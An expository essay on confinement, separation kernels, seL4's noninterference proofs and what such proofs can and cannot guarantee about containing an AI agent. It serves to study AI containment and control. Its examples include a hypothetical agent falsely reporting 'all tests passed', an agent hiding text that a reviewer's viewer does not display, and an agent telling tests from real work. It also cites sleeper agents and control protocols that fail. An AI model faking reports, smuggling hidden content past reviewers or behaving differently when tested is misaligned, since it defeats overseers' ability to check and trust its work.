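# What isolation and noninterference proofs imply about an AI system's behavior

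## Background: confinement, separation kernels and permitted channels

An isolation proof is a machine-checked proof about an operating-system kernel, the program with full control of a computer's hardware. It shows that the kernel keeps other programs apart except where a written policy permits a connection. Engineers have used such proofs in aircraft, where a hijacked camera driver must not reach the flight controls. The proofs are now relevant to artificial intelligence because companies run AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that write and execute code with little supervision. Some of these agents have gone beyond their instructions and hacked outside websites, according to Republic World's *OpenShell And Sentry Watchdog*, a news report from September 2026.

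The strongest of these proofs establish noninterference, which means roughly that what one part of the machine observes would be the same if another part, with no permission to influence it, had done nothing. The proof holds for every program that could run in isolation, so people can rely on it without understanding an AI system's aims. For the same reason, it can't show what a particular AI system will send through the connections that the policy permits. People who accept both points can still disagree about how useful the proof is. One may think that it contains any AI, another that harm will still pass through the permitted output, and a third that isolation is useful only when combined with checks on that output.

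### The confinement problem

Lampson described the problem underlying these proofs before the proofs existed, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer gives data to a service, which is a program that someone else wrote and owns. Ordinary access controls can stop the service from opening files the customer never granted it, but the service may still fail to perform as advertised, or it may leak the customer's data to the service's owner. Lampson set aside the first problem, for which he saw no general technical remedy "short of program certification", and noted that a cheated customer at least has the incorrect outputs as evidence. A leak usually leaves no evidence, and he called the task of preventing leaks the confinement problem.

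Lampson wanted a method that would work for an arbitrary program. He accepted that some programs might stop working under confinement, so long as no confined program could leak information. Isolation proofs are likewise meant to hold for arbitrary programs, which is why they suit software that nobody fully understands.

Lampson listed the ways that he could think of for a service to leak a caller's data to the service's owner. The service can save the data until its owner next calls it, write a file into the owner's directory, or send a message to a program that the owner controls. Other methods are less obvious. Suppose the operating system refuses to open a file for writing while another program has it open for reading. The service can then signal by opening a file for reading or leaving it closed, and the owner's program can detect which by trying to open the same file for writing. Three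 such files, one for the data and two to synchronize sender and receiver, are enough to send a stream of bits, even though the service has no permission to write anything. A service can also vary its load on the machine while a program running alongside it measures the slowdown.

These leaks fall into three groups in Lampson's scheme. Storage channels run through anything the operating system maintains that the service can alter and an outsider can read, file locks included. Legitimate channels are outputs that the service is supposed to produce. Covert channels run through things that nobody intended to carry information, such as the load on the machine. (Later writers usually count storage channels as covert too.)

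Lampson's example of a legitimate channel is the bill. The service's owner must get a copy, so no rule can abolish the channel. A service that has read the customer's data can encode some of that data in the amount billed. If the last two digits are free to vary, a single bill can take a hundred values, which is between six and seven bits. Lampson thought a suitably restricted form of bill would reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that reaching zero would take more drastic measures.

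Lampson proposed a rule he called masking, under which the caller determines everything that the confined program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. To mask the bill, the vendor publishes a tariff, the customer computes the amount, and the service can refuse the job if it disagrees. Lampson compared this to the purchase orders that industrial buyers already used. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert ones seemed to reduce performance unreasonably.

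Masking works for a bill because the customer can calculate the correct bill without the service's help. The customer can't do the same for the service's main product, or there would be no reason to call the service. This hardly mattered in Lampson's setting. The product went back to the customer, who owned the data, so it could not leak anything to the wrong person. An AI agent's main product also goes to the people who commissioned it, but the worry includes what they will do after reading it. This is much closer to the injury that Lampson set aside. He took comfort in bad output being its own evidence, but that holds only where the customer can recognise bad output.

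### Rushby's separation kernel

The simplest confinement rule is total isolation, which forbids a confined program to call any other program. Lampson dismissed it as "quite impractical", because even a seemingly harmless request to the operating system can leak information. Some shared software has to run beneath the confined program, and someone has to establish that this software deserves trust.

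By 1981 several projects had tried to do this with a kernel that enforced a single security policy over the whole machine. In *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, Rushby (1981) argued that this approach was failing, and used print queue software as one example. Under the usual military policy, information may flow only from lower classifications to higher ones. The print queue has to run at the highest classification so that it can read every user's files. The kernel then forbids it from deleting a low-classification file after printing, because deletion counts as writing to a lower classification. Designers solved this by exempting the print queue, and then other programs, from the rule. These exemptions left no clear statement of what a proof about the whole system should establish.

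Rushby's alternative starts from a design in which each component runs on its own computer in its own box, and a short list of wires joins the boxes. Much of the security then follows from the physical layout, and the rest depends on a few trusted components with small, definite jobs. A separation kernel reproduces this arrangement on a single processor. It gives each component a partition with its own memory and running time. From inside, a partition must be indistinguishable from a separate computer connected to the others only by the listed wires. The larger security policy stays in the choice of wires and the trusted components, not in the kernel.

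Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts traffic between a computer and a network. A "red" component receives readable data from the computer, a cryptographic unit encrypts it, and a "black" component sends the result out. Red must also pass packet headers to black unencrypted, so a second line, the bypass, connects them directly. The red software is too large to verify, and the kernel would not stop it from sending secret text over the bypass. Rushby therefore placed a small program, the censor, on that line to check that the traffic looks like legitimate header exchanges. He claimed only that a fairly simple censor could reduce the illicit traffic to an acceptable rate. The kernel only has to ensure that red and black cannot communicate except through the cryptographic unit and the censor.

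Rushby used an indirect argument to prove that there is no third route. A wire inside a computer is a shared object, a piece of memory that one partition writes and another reads. The verifier cuts the wire by giving the writer and the reader separate copies. If red and black are then completely isolated from each other, the wires that the verifier cut were the only ones.

Complete isolation is easier to state exactly. Let REDABS be the function that takes a state of the whole machine and returns the part of it that red can see, and let BLACKABS do the same for black. Suppose the machine carries out an operation on red's behalf and moves from state *s* to state *t*. Two equations must hold:

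- REDABS(*t*) = REDOP(REDABS(*s*)), where REDOP is the operation as a private red computer would perform it. Red's view changes exactly as it would if red had a machine to itself.
- BLACKABS(*t*) = BLACKABS(*s*). Black's view does not change at all.

Four further conditions cover input and output devices and the choice of which operation runs next. Rushby called the whole method proof of separability.

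The order of the steps matters for AI because the verifier cuts the permitted wires before proving isolation, so the theorem doesn't cover what those wires carry. Rushby intended that content to be checked separately. He left the bypass to the censor, and in another of his examples, a message exchange called the ACCAT Guard, a Security Watch Officer viewed messages from the highly classified side to the less classified side on a screen and decided whether each could go through.

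### seL4

The best-known kernel with isolation proofs is seL4, a microkernel, meaning it contains only the functions that cannot work anywhere else. It manages access to memory, processor time, hardware interrupts and messages between programs. File systems, networking and nearly all device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts the kernel at about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system. A program on seL4 can access an object only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies the object and the rights over it. Capabilities make seL4 more general than Rushby's design, and a system builder can distribute them so that the partitions have only the listed connections.

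seL4's developers finished the first proof on 29 July 2009 (seL4 Foundation, *seL4 News*). It took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of C, and Heiser says the proofs now total well over a million lines. A program called Isabelle/HOL checks the reasoning from the security properties down to the C code, so a sceptical reader can concentrate on what the theorems state and what they assume about hardware and configuration. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the verification, announced on 21 August that it had completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors.

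### Four claims behind the word "verified"

People who call a system "verified" may mean any of four claims. Three are about the kernel, and the fourth is about the program inside a partition.

The first claim is functional correctness, which means that the kernel's code does what its specification describes and nothing else. A specification is a formal statement of intended behaviour. A kernel could be functionally correct even if its specification let every program read all of memory. As Heiser writes, functional correctness does not guarantee a "good" specification. The developers of seL4 addressed this by also proving security properties of the specification.

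The seL4 Foundation defines integrity as the property that no program can change data without permission. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article on seL4 in aircraft, gives an example in which component A's only right over component B is to send it messages. Outside itself, A can then change at most B's message buffer and the record of whether B is running or waiting. Integrity limits where A can write, but not what its messages mean or what B does after reading them.

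Confidentiality, the counterpart of integrity for reading, means that no program can read data without permission or infer it through the channels that the proof covers. *seL4: From general purpose to a proof of information flow enforcement* (Murray, Matichuk, Brassil and colleagues, 2013) presented the first machine-checked proof of this kind for the C code of a general-purpose microkernel. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* adds availability, meaning that one program cannot interfere with another's access to resources, but the arguments about AI depend mostly on integrity and confidentiality.

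The kernel proofs neither show nor assume that the program inside a partition behaves well. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proof Implies* recommends integrity as a way to run large bodies of untrusted code that "have no hope of being formally verified". In the 2017 flight test described in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, testers attacked an autonomous helicopter in mid-air with rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick. The attack compromised some subsystems, so programs inside the partitions were behaving badly, but the aircraft kept flying safely.

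Even a system-level security claim depends on more than the kernel. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, lists four ingredients: a suitable policy, correct initialisation, a kernel that enforces the policy, and trusted components that do their jobs. On a smaller research drone in the same programme as the helicopter, the secrecy of the cryptographic keys depended on both isolation and the correct behaviour of the one component that held them. The seL4 Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions on seL4* answers "Not automatically, no" to the question of whether running seL4 makes a system secure.

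The same division appears in products without a verified kernel. In September 2026, Nvidia announced a restricted workspace for AI agents, with rules on which files an agent may open or change and which websites it may reach. Republic World noted that the product would not stop a model from being deceitful or making mistakes.

### A research agent and its flow policy

Suppose a laboratory gives an AI research agent, A, a partition of its own on a machine with a separation kernel. A improves the laboratory's software. It reads from a code store, C, and sends patches (proposed changes to the code) and a written report to a reviewer, R, who is a person at a terminal, perhaps with some checking programs. A vault, V, holds model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model and that a thief would most want to copy. The network, N, leads to the rest of the world, and R can publish to it.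 The flow policy, the list of which partition may influence which, then looks like this:

| From | To A | To C | To R | To V | To N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, research agent | – | no | patches, report | no | no |
| C, code store | code | – | no | no | no |
| R, reviewer | no | no | – | no | publications |
| V, weight vault | no | no | no | – | no |
| N, network | no | no | no | no | – |

Three cells contain a permitted channel, a connection that the policy allows regardless of what passes over it. The kernel must enforce every "no", and some are harder to enforce than they look. For example, A may read C but not influence it, so reading must leave no mark that another partition can detect. Lampson's file-lock example shows how easily it can leave one. Someone building on seL4 might give A a read-only view of the memory that holds the code.

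If the kernel's integrity and confidentiality theorems apply to this machine, A cannot copy the weights out of V, open a connection to N or alter the code in C, regardless of its capabilities or goals. The theorems do not establish whether a patch contains a deliberate flaw, whether the report is true or what R publishes. Although A has no connection to N, its writing can still reach the public internet if R reads it and sends it on. R has the same role as the censor in Rushby's design and the Watch Officer in the Guard.

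The laboratory could remove this opening by deleting the one permitted entry in A's row. Nothing A did would then affect anything outside its partition in any way the theorem covers, which is as close to perfect safety as isolation can come. But the patches would never leave the partition, so running A would be pointless. An agent is useful because somebody or something outside acts on what it produces, so every useful design has at least one permitted channel out. Even letting R see only whether A has finished its task opens a channel of one bit.

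Designers can keep the channel narrow and have good reason to. But Lampson's restricted bill carried at most tens of bits, while a thousand-word report has about 6,000 characters, or about 48,000 bits as plain text, not counting the patches. R also cannot apply Lampson's masking rule to the report, because a reviewer who could determine its contents in advance would not need the agent to write it.

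## What a noninterference theorem says, and what follows from it

The research agent's flow policy mostly prohibits information flows, and a proof about the machine has to define that prohibition exactly. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines it by comparing a run that includes A's actions to the same run without them.

### The definition

Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restated the definition in a notation that the seL4 proofs later adapted. It starts from a simple model of a computer:

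- a set of states, each a complete record of what the machine holds at one moment, with *s*₀ as the initial state
- a set of actions, such as writing to memory or sending a message
- a function step(*s*, *a*), which gives the state that follows when action *a* happens in state *s*
- a function output(*s*, *a*), which gives the result that comes back to whoever performs *a* in state *s*

If α is a sequence of actions, run(*s*, α) is the state that the machine reaches by performing them in order from *s*.

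Defining security also requires a function and a policy. The function dom(*a*) gives the partition that performs action *a*. The policy is a relation between partitions, where *u* → *v* means *u* may influence *v* and *u* ↛ *v* means it may not. Every partition may influence itself. The research agent's table has these arrows between different partitions: C → A, A → R and R → N.

Now take a sequence α and an observing partition *v*. Delete from α every action by a partition that may not influence *v*, and keep the rest in order. The result is purge(α, *v*). The machine is secure for the policy if the following equation holds for every sequence α and every action *a*:

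output(run(*s*₀, α), *a*) = output(run(*s*₀, purge(α, dom(*a*))), *a*)

Rushby suggests reading *a* as an experiment run from a partition to find out something about the earlier actions. The left side is the result when all of those actions happened, and the right side is the result when only the ones allowed to influence that partition happened. If the two sides are always equal, no experiment reveals anything about the deleted actions.

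The equation refers to actions but not to the programs that produced them. It must hold for every sequence of actions, including any produced by a calculator, a virus or an AI agent.

The Purdue University lecture slides *Noninterference* list three assumptions behind the original definition: the initial state contains nothing sensitive, information enters only through commands, and outputs are the only way to get information. If the weights are already in memory at *s*₀, deleting the vault V's actions does not delete them, so a machine could leak them equally in both runs and still satisfy the equation. A modeller can avoid this by treating the weights as something V loads during the run. The assumption about outputs excludes anything a partition learns from how long an action takes, unless the model counts time as an output.

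### A run of six actions

Suppose the laboratory has withdrawn R's permission to publish, which leaves A and R with no route to N. The machine then performs these actions:

1. V loads the model weights into its own memory.
2. C puts a new revision of the code where A can read it.
3. N writes "hello" on a public page.
4. A reads the code and sends R the report "patch safe".
5. R tries to add the latest report to the public page.
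6. N reads the public page.

Action 6 is N's experiment, and α consists of actions 1 to 5. Only N may influence N under this policy, so the purge deletes actions 1, 2, 4 and 5 and leaves action 3. In the full run, the kernel blocks R's attempt to post and N reads "hello". N also reads "hello" in the purged run, so the equation holds.

If a faulty kernel let R's post through, N would read "hello, patch safe" in the full run and "hello" in the purged one, and that difference alone would refute the theorem. Matching output in this one case proves very little, because the equation must also hold when A sends a million messages or when R tries to post before A has reported.

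### Checking single steps

Nobody can check infinitely many sequences one at a time. Goguen and Meseguer therefore showed in a second paper that it is enough to check single steps, using what they called unwinding conditions. For each partition *u*, the verifier chooses a relation *s* ~ᵤ *t*, meaning that states *s* and *t* look the same to *u*. Two states might look the same to N, for example, when N's memory and the public page have the same contents in both. In Rushby's version, the relations must satisfy three conditions:

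- **Output consistency.** If *s* and *t* look the same to the partition that performs *a*, then output(*s*, *a*) = output(*t*, *a*).
- **Local respect.** If dom(*a*) ↛ *u*, then *s* ~ᵤ step(*s*, *a*). An action by a partition that may not influence *u* leaves *u*'s view unchanged.
- **Step consistency.** If *s* ~ᵤ *t*, then step(*s*, *a*) ~ᵤ step(*t*, *a*). Two states that look the same to *u* still do so after the same action.

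The proof that these conditions are enough compares two machines that start in the same state, one performing the full run and the other the purged run. When an action survives the purge, both machines perform it, and step consistency keeps them looking the same to *u*. When the purge has deleted an action, only the machine with the full run performs it, and local respect ensures that *u*'s view does not change. The machines therefore still look the same to *u* after a run of any length, and output consistency gives the same result on both.

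For the run above, most of the proof consists of showing that actions 1, 2, 4 and 5 don't change N's memory or the public page. The two equations in Rushby's 1981 method serve much the same purpose. The one that keeps black's view fixed is local respect, and the one for red's view implies step consistency for red's own actions.

Rushby also proved the converse, that whenever a machine satisfies the purge equation, some choice of relations satisfies all three conditions. Verifiers can therefore work with single steps without excluding any secure machine, although the right relations may still be hard to find.

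### When the reviewer may publish

Now suppose the laboratory restores R → N. Action 5 succeeds, and N reads "hello, patch safe". The purge for N keeps R's action but still deletes A's, because A ↛ N. In the purged run, R has received no report and has nothing to post, so N reads "hello". The two results differ, so the definition classes the machine as insecure even though it does what the laboratory wanted.

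The problem is that A ↛ N forbids all influence, including influence through R. The laboratory could add A → N to the policy, but this would also let A write to the network directly. Rushby found the same problem in his encryption device, where red must reach black only through the cryptographic unit or the bypass. He concluded that the plain definition makes sense only for transitive policies, in which *u* → *v* and *v* → *w* together imply *u* → *w*. The research agent's policy is not transitive even without publishing, because C may influence A and A may influence R, but C may not influence R, even though A's report depends on the code.

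Rushby reports that Goguen and Meseguer's original definition for intransitive policies was incorrect. Haigh and Young then found a satisfactory one, but Rushby argued that their theorem about single steps was probably either false or true of very few systems. Others had found a subtle flaw in Rushby's 1981 argument about cutting the wires, although the method for proving complete isolation still worked after minor repairs. Rushby checked his new result with a theorem prover.

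Haigh and Young's idea was to delete an action only if no later chain of permitted influences could carry its effect to the observer. Rushby made this precise with a function, sources(α, *u*), which collects the partitions that can pass information to *u* during α. It works backwards from the end of the sequence:

- For the empty sequence, the set contains only *u*.
- For an action *a* followed by a sequence α, add dom(*a*) to sources(α, *u*) if dom(*a*) may influence some partition already in that set. Otherwise leave the set as it is.

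The intransitive purge, ipurge, keeps an action if the partition performing it belongs to the set calculated from that action and those after it. The security equation is the same as before, with ipurge in place of purge.

In the example, the set for N starts as {N}. Action 5 adds R, because R → N. Action 4 adds A, because A → R. Action 3 belongs to N, which is already in the set. Action 2 adds C, because C → A. Action 1 adds nothing, because V is not allowed to influence any other partition. The intransitive purge therefore deletes only action 1.

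| | Plain purge, R may not publish | Plain purge, R may publish | Intransitive purge, R may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. V loads weights | deleted | deleted | deleted |
| 2. C provides code | deleted | deleted | kept |
| 3. N writes "hello" | kept | kept | kept |
| 4. A reports to R | deleted | deleted | kept |
| 5. R posts the report | deleted | kept | kept |
| N reads after the full run | hello | hello, patch safe | hello, patch safe |
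| N reads after the purged run | hello | hello | hello, patch safe |

The order of the actions now matters. If R tries to post before A reports, no action by R follows A's report, so the intransitive purge deletes it. The equation then requires that the report have no effect on N.

The unwinding conditions need one change, which is to replace step consistency with weak step consistency. The weaker condition applies only when *s* and *t* look the same to both the observer and the partition performing the action. When R posts to the page, the new contents may therefore depend only on what N or R could see.

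Rushby illustrated the difference with a machine that has three registers. Two partitions each write a number into their own register, an intermediary puts the sum into the third, and a reader can see only the third. This machine satisfies the new conditions, which rule out an insecure variant where the reader adds the first two registers without waiting for the intermediary.

He also derived a rule that is easier to apply to a real configuration. If *u* can alter a memory location that *v* can observe, the policy must contain *u* → *v*. Following this rule guarantees intransitive noninterference, provided that the machine enforces its access rights properly and an action uses only data that its partition may observe. A designer can therefore check that there is no location that A can write and N can read.

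The guarantee about N is now much weaker. While R could not publish, N saw the same page whatever A did. With publishing restored, the theorem guarantees only that A's actions cannot affect N unless R acts afterwards. It does not restrict what R does in between, which Rushby, writing about the components of his encryption device, called "a separate problem". R could be a careful reviewer who tests every patch or a script that forwards every report unread, and the system would satisfy the definition either way.

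R can forward text that the person at its terminal never sees. Suppose A's report file contains hidden text that R's viewer does not display, and R posts the whole file. R acted after A, so the intransitive purge keeps A's action and the equation still holds. The definition treats R as a partition and does not consider what its viewer displays. Anyone relying on the reviewer therefore has to check both what reaches the partition and what the person sees.

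Noninterference also has several competing definitions for policies of this kind, so a claim of "intransitive noninterference" is incomplete without the definition used. In *Architectural Refinement and Notions of Intransitive Noninterference*, van der Meyden (2012) studied what happens under a range of these definitions when a designer splits a component into smaller ones, as the laboratory would if it split R into a checking program and a person.

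### Why a single run cannot settle the question

A laboratory cannot establish noninterference by recording everything its agent does, for reasons Clarkson and Schneider (2009) explained in *Hyperproperties*. They call the sequence of states in one run a trace. Many security rules are trace properties, meaning that one can judge each trace separately. Their example is a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading a file. A log that shows such a write proves a violation without reference to any other run.

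Noninterference requires a comparison. Whether one trace is acceptable depends on whether the system also has another trace, with the secret commands removed and the same public events. Clarkson and Schneider therefore define a security policy of this kind as a set of permitted systems, where each system is itself a set of traces. They call it a hyperproperty. For a deterministic system T with secret inputs and public events, Goguen and Meseguer's requirement becomes:

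For every trace *t* in T, there is a trace *t*′ in T that has no secret inputs and the same public events as *t*.

A secure machine could produce a log of the six actions in which N reads "hello". An insecure machine, on which A secretly chooses whether the page will contain "hello" or "good day", could produce the same log if A chose "hello". Someone who has only the log cannot tell the two machines apart, because that requires knowing what N would have read if A had acted differently. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) makes the general point that nobody can judge information-flow requirements from individual executions, and surveys logics and algorithms for comparing executions.

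Two runs can be enough to refute a property of this kind. Observational determinism, for example, requires runs that start out looking the same to a public user to go on looking the same, so two finite runs that start out looking the same to that user and then diverge refute it. Verifiers can therefore use a technique called self-composition. They join two copies of a program, give both the same public inputs and possibly different secrets, and prove that the public results match. This turns a question about two runs of one program into an ordinary question about one run of a larger program. The unwinding conditions also work with pairs, which is why they refer to two states, *s* and *t*.

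The need to compare runs causes a problem when developers prove a property of a specification and want it to hold for the code. They usually use refinement, which means showing that the specification permits everything the code can do. This is enough for trace properties, because removing possible runs cannot introduce a forbidden one. It is not always enough for hyperproperties, so developers can refine a secure system into an insecure one, as the Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* notes.

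Clarkson and Schneider give an example in which a specification permits a program to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit *h*. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever *h* is, so they reveal nothing about it. Code that always outputs *h* satisfies this specification, but it reveals the secret every time it runs. The leak is possible because the specification is nondeterministic and leaves the choice of output open. A kernel specification that leaves open which partition runs next could have the same problem, because the code might make that choice using secret data.

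### What the seL4 developers proved

These difficulties shaped the seL4 theorem. *Formal System Verification for Trustworthy Embedded Systems* (Andronick, Klein and Murray, 2012) describes a definition that survives refinement because it requires all possible results of two equivalent runs to look the same to the observer. Two runs with the same starting state and the same actions can therefore never show the observer different outcomes. The program that may output 0, 1 or *h* already fails as a specification, because 0 and 1 are both possible from the same start. A specification that meets the requirement leaves the code no choice that a partition could see. To meet it, the developers had to make parts of seL4's specification more concrete to remove such choices.

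An operating system call does not carry the name of the partition that made it. The kernel identifies the partition by checking which program is running, so dom depends on the current state as well as on the action. The theorem therefore has to cover the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides what runs next. The model treats the scheduler as a separate partition that may influence every other partition, but none of them may influence it. Without that restriction, A could send information to any other partition by affecting the scheduler's decisions.

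With these changes, the theorem compares two starting states, *s* and *t*, and two sequences of actions. If the states look the same to the scheduler and to every partition that can pass information to the observer, and the two sequences become identical after the intransitive purge, then the observer's view is the same at the end of both runs. Because *s* and *t* may differ in V's memory, the theorem covers weights that were in the vault from the beginning, which the original definition did not.

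The developers proved this by checking single steps. Their integrity condition is local respect, and their confidentiality condition is a form of weak step consistency. Andronick and colleagues showed that the two conditions together are equivalent to noninterference.

By September 2012, Andronick and colleagues had proved confidentiality for about 98 percent of the kernel's specification. The proof did not yet cover the scheduler or the handling of interrupts, which are signals from hardware devices, and both leaked information. The scheduler's choices for one partition could depend on the behaviour of another, and one partition could learn that an interrupt had arrived for another. The developers had to change the kernel to fix these leaks before the proof could be completed. The finished theorem that Murray and colleagues published in 2013 applies to the 8,830 lines of C that implemented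 seL4, and it rests on assumptions about the hardware and the code outside the proof.

A system builder gets this guarantee only by configuring the kernel to match the theorem. According to the seL4 Foundation, confidentiality holds between the domains of seL4's domain scheduler, which are the theorem's partitions, and not between arbitrary threads. If a laboratory ran A and V as two threads in the same domain, the theorem would not cover confidentiality between them. The builder must also distribute capabilities so that isolated components have no write access to one another. In some configurations, a verified program can set up the capabilities from a written description when the machine starts. The available proofs differ between processors and configurations, so knowing that a product uses seL4 is not enough to tell which proofs apply to it.

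### Two programs that satisfy the same theorem

Suppose the laboratory has done all of this correctly. Let K be the machine without a program in A, and let K[*p*] be the same machine with program *p* in A. The theorem is that K[*p*] satisfies the flow policy for every *p*.

Suppose program *p* runs the tests on its patch and sends R the result, while program *q* sends "all tests passed" without running anything. If both are given a patch that fails its tests, R receives a true report from *p* and a false one from *q*. Each program sent one message through the channel from A to R and affected nothing else outside A, so K[*p*] and K[*q*] both satisfy the policy.

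The theorem does not imply that A's reports are true, because it also holds for *q*, whose report is false. It also does not imply any other property that some programs in the partition have and others lack, because it holds for the programs that lack the property too. The agent's competence and honesty are both such properties.

McLean argues in *Security Models and Information Flow* that a model of information flow must treat programs as explicit inputs to handle causes properly. This is easy in the seL4 version because A's program is data in A's memory, so *p* and *q* are two starting states that differ only inside A. The theorem guarantees that C and V cannot distinguish the two programs. The guarantee does not extend to R once A sends R a message, because A is allowed to influence R.

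A more detailed proof about the kernel would not change this conclusion, because the argument depends only on the words "for every program". Proving that the reports are true requires another premise, which could be a fact about the particular program in A or a change to the design that takes the relevant task away from A. For instance, the laboratory could run the tests in a separate partition T, which receives the patch from A and sends the results directly to R. Program *q* could still send a false report of its own, but it could affect T's results only through the patch it submits. The proof would then need both isolation and a separate argument that T runs the tests correctly even if the patch is hostile.

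The conclusion also depends on A having a permitted outgoing channel. Without one, *p* and *q* would look identical to every other partition. Narrowing the channel limits the number of possible messages, but *q* can still send the false one.

### What the theorem does guarantee

The theorem is valuable for partitions that A cannot reach because it holds "for every program". A partition is unconnected if no chain of permitted channels leads to it from A. In the research agent's table, C and V are unconnected. Deleting A's actions from any run doesn't change the sequence left after purging for V, because the purge removes those actions anyway. V therefore gets the same results with or without them. Anything that is true of V's results in every run without the agent must also be true with any agent in A.

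If the laboratory can show that V's stored weights remain unchanged in every run without the agent, it can conclude that they also remain unchanged with the agent, without examining the agent. The conclusion would hold even for a model that nobody has built yet. Testing cannot establish this, because tests cover only the agents and situations that somebody tried.

Andronick and colleagues use the same reasoning for invariants, which are facts that remain true throughout a run. If the kernel enforces integrity and an invariant does not depend on anything an untrusted component can modify, the component cannot break it. Components that could break the invariant need their own proofs.

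Their main example is a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks and must prevent information from passing between them. The router inside it is a copy of Linux with millions of lines of code. It can access only one of the two networks during its lifetime, so nobody has to verify it. To switch networks, a small manager program destroys the router and starts a new one. The manager has access to both networks, so the developers must prove that it behaves correctly. In the research agent's machine, A corresponds to the router and R to the manager, except that R is partly a person.

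The theorem also protects secrets held in V. Because V may influence no other partition, nothing that A, R or N observes depends on what V contains, even if R publishes everything it receives. But this protection covers only the copy of the weights in V. If A runs on the same weights, it has a copy in its own memory and can put pieces of that copy in its report without involving V.

The "no" between R and A provides another guarantee. R may not influence A, directly or through another partition, so A's observations are the same whether the reviewer reads every report, reads none or is absent. An agent in A therefore cannot make its good behavior depend on whether the reviewer is at the terminal. It could still look for clues in the code it receives from C, since the policy permits C to influence A. If the laboratory uses artificial code for tests and real code for work, the agent may be able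 to tell when it is being tested.

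## The case that verified isolation contains any AI, whatever its aims

A laboratory that fears its agent might steal model weights can train the agent not to, search its internals for signs of the intention, or read the reasoning it writes before it acts. These methods all depend on facts about the model that nobody can yet prove. The isolation theorem for the vault V does not depend on such facts, because it holds for every program in A's partition, including a deceitful agent.

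*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) compares this kind of protection to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop by gravity when active control is lost. The paper contrasts it with methods that act on the model, and cites experiments in which those methods fell short. "Sleeper agents", models that behave differently in training and in use, kept their bad behavior through standard safety training. Models' written reasoning did not always match how they reached their answers. Protocols for controlling a hostile model made attacks less successful but did not stop them all.

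A computation harms nobody until it affects something outside the machine. A verified kernel confines an agent's effects to a short list of channels, and a verified program on each channel can refuse any request that breaks a written rule. If both proofs hold and their assumptions are true, no agent can break the rule, even one far more capable than its builders. A laboratory that upgrades to a better model doesn't need a new proof, although it would need new tests, because the old model's test results are weak evidence about the new one.

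This argument depends on the proof, because a small and careful design is not enough. Heiser points to critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial operating systems built on microkernels that nobody had verified in this way.

### What advocates claim

This view could be called "provable containment", but the following two statements from seL4's developers are narrower and are not about AI. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* says that the kernel "guarantees isolation between subsystems except for well-defined communication channels". In the *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts*, Ryan Barry of Proofcraft writes that integrity, availability and confidentiality together "guarantee isolation between applications in critical systems".

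Other speakers at the conference were more cautious. Martin Dehnel-Wild is chief scientist of Kry10, which builds an operating system on seL4. His abstract describes security in economic terms, as making attacks so expensive that adversaries go elsewhere, "rather than a quest for perfection". That may be a sensible aim against human criminals, but it is less reassuring against an AI that finds attacks with little effort. Anjana Rajan, who worked on formal methods policy at the White House, warned in her keynote abstract that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability".

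Claims about AI agents tend to be bolder. InferNode gives each agent its own restricted view of a machine's files and credentials, and the vendor's web page describes the design as "formally proven correct", with "billions of states verified". A count of states suggests an exhaustive search through a finite model of the software. Such a search can establish how the model behaves, but someone still has to show that the model matches the code, and a vendor's web page is not independent evidence of that.

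*Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (2026) describes its aim as "formally verifying the cage, not the model's objectives". It uses Z3, an automatic solver, to find certain kinds of arithmetic flaw in the source code of sandboxes, the restricted environments in which companies run AI systems. The paper acknowledges that this is less complete than what seL4's developers did. A sandbox with no arithmetic flaws can still give an agent access it should not have.

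### Tegmark and Omohundro's argument

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the most ambitious case for using proof to control AI. Its central claim is that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible".

Tegmark and Omohundro rely on the fact that a proof is easier to check than to find. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding the right one can be extremely hard. Checking is easy by comparison, and one checker for MetaMath, a formal language for mathematics, is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the proof's length. People can therefore accept a proof from an AI they distrust if they trust the checker and understand the statement it has checked. Tegmark and Omohundro write that this holds "independent of the alignment status" of the AI that produced the proof, where alignment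 means how well an AI's aims match what people want.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that safety requires proof, not weaker evidence. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because computers have a finite number of states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AI may find that way and, if it is malicious, will use it.

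This inference works for a complete description of a finite machine. One could in principle list every state the machine can reach and check each one, so a safe machine always has a proof, even if it is far too long to write down. But a proof can exist without anyone having found it, so a sandbox that nobody has verified might still have no flaws. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that infrastructure could be safe without explicit proofs, but reply that people would then have to rely on beliefs and evidence, which an adversary can manipulate. Their argument also applies only to the machine as described, so a proof cannot rule out an attack through something the description leaves out.

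Their proposal covers much more than a kernel. They want hardware that acts only after checking a proof that the action meets a specification, which they call a provable contract. In their main example, terrorists use an AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. The chips running the AI, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so an AI that got past one barrier would still face the others.

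Tegmark and Omohundro prefer such checks to human approval partly because an AI might persuade, bribe or blackmail the humans. In the research agent's machine, this would mean replacing the person at R with a checker. It is hard to write down what the checker should require, and critics dispute that anyone can do this for a property like "safe for humans". Tegmark and Omohundro answer that easier specifications, such as one requiring that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, would already help a great deal. Isolation is also one of the easier properties to specify, since Rushby's definition fits on one line.

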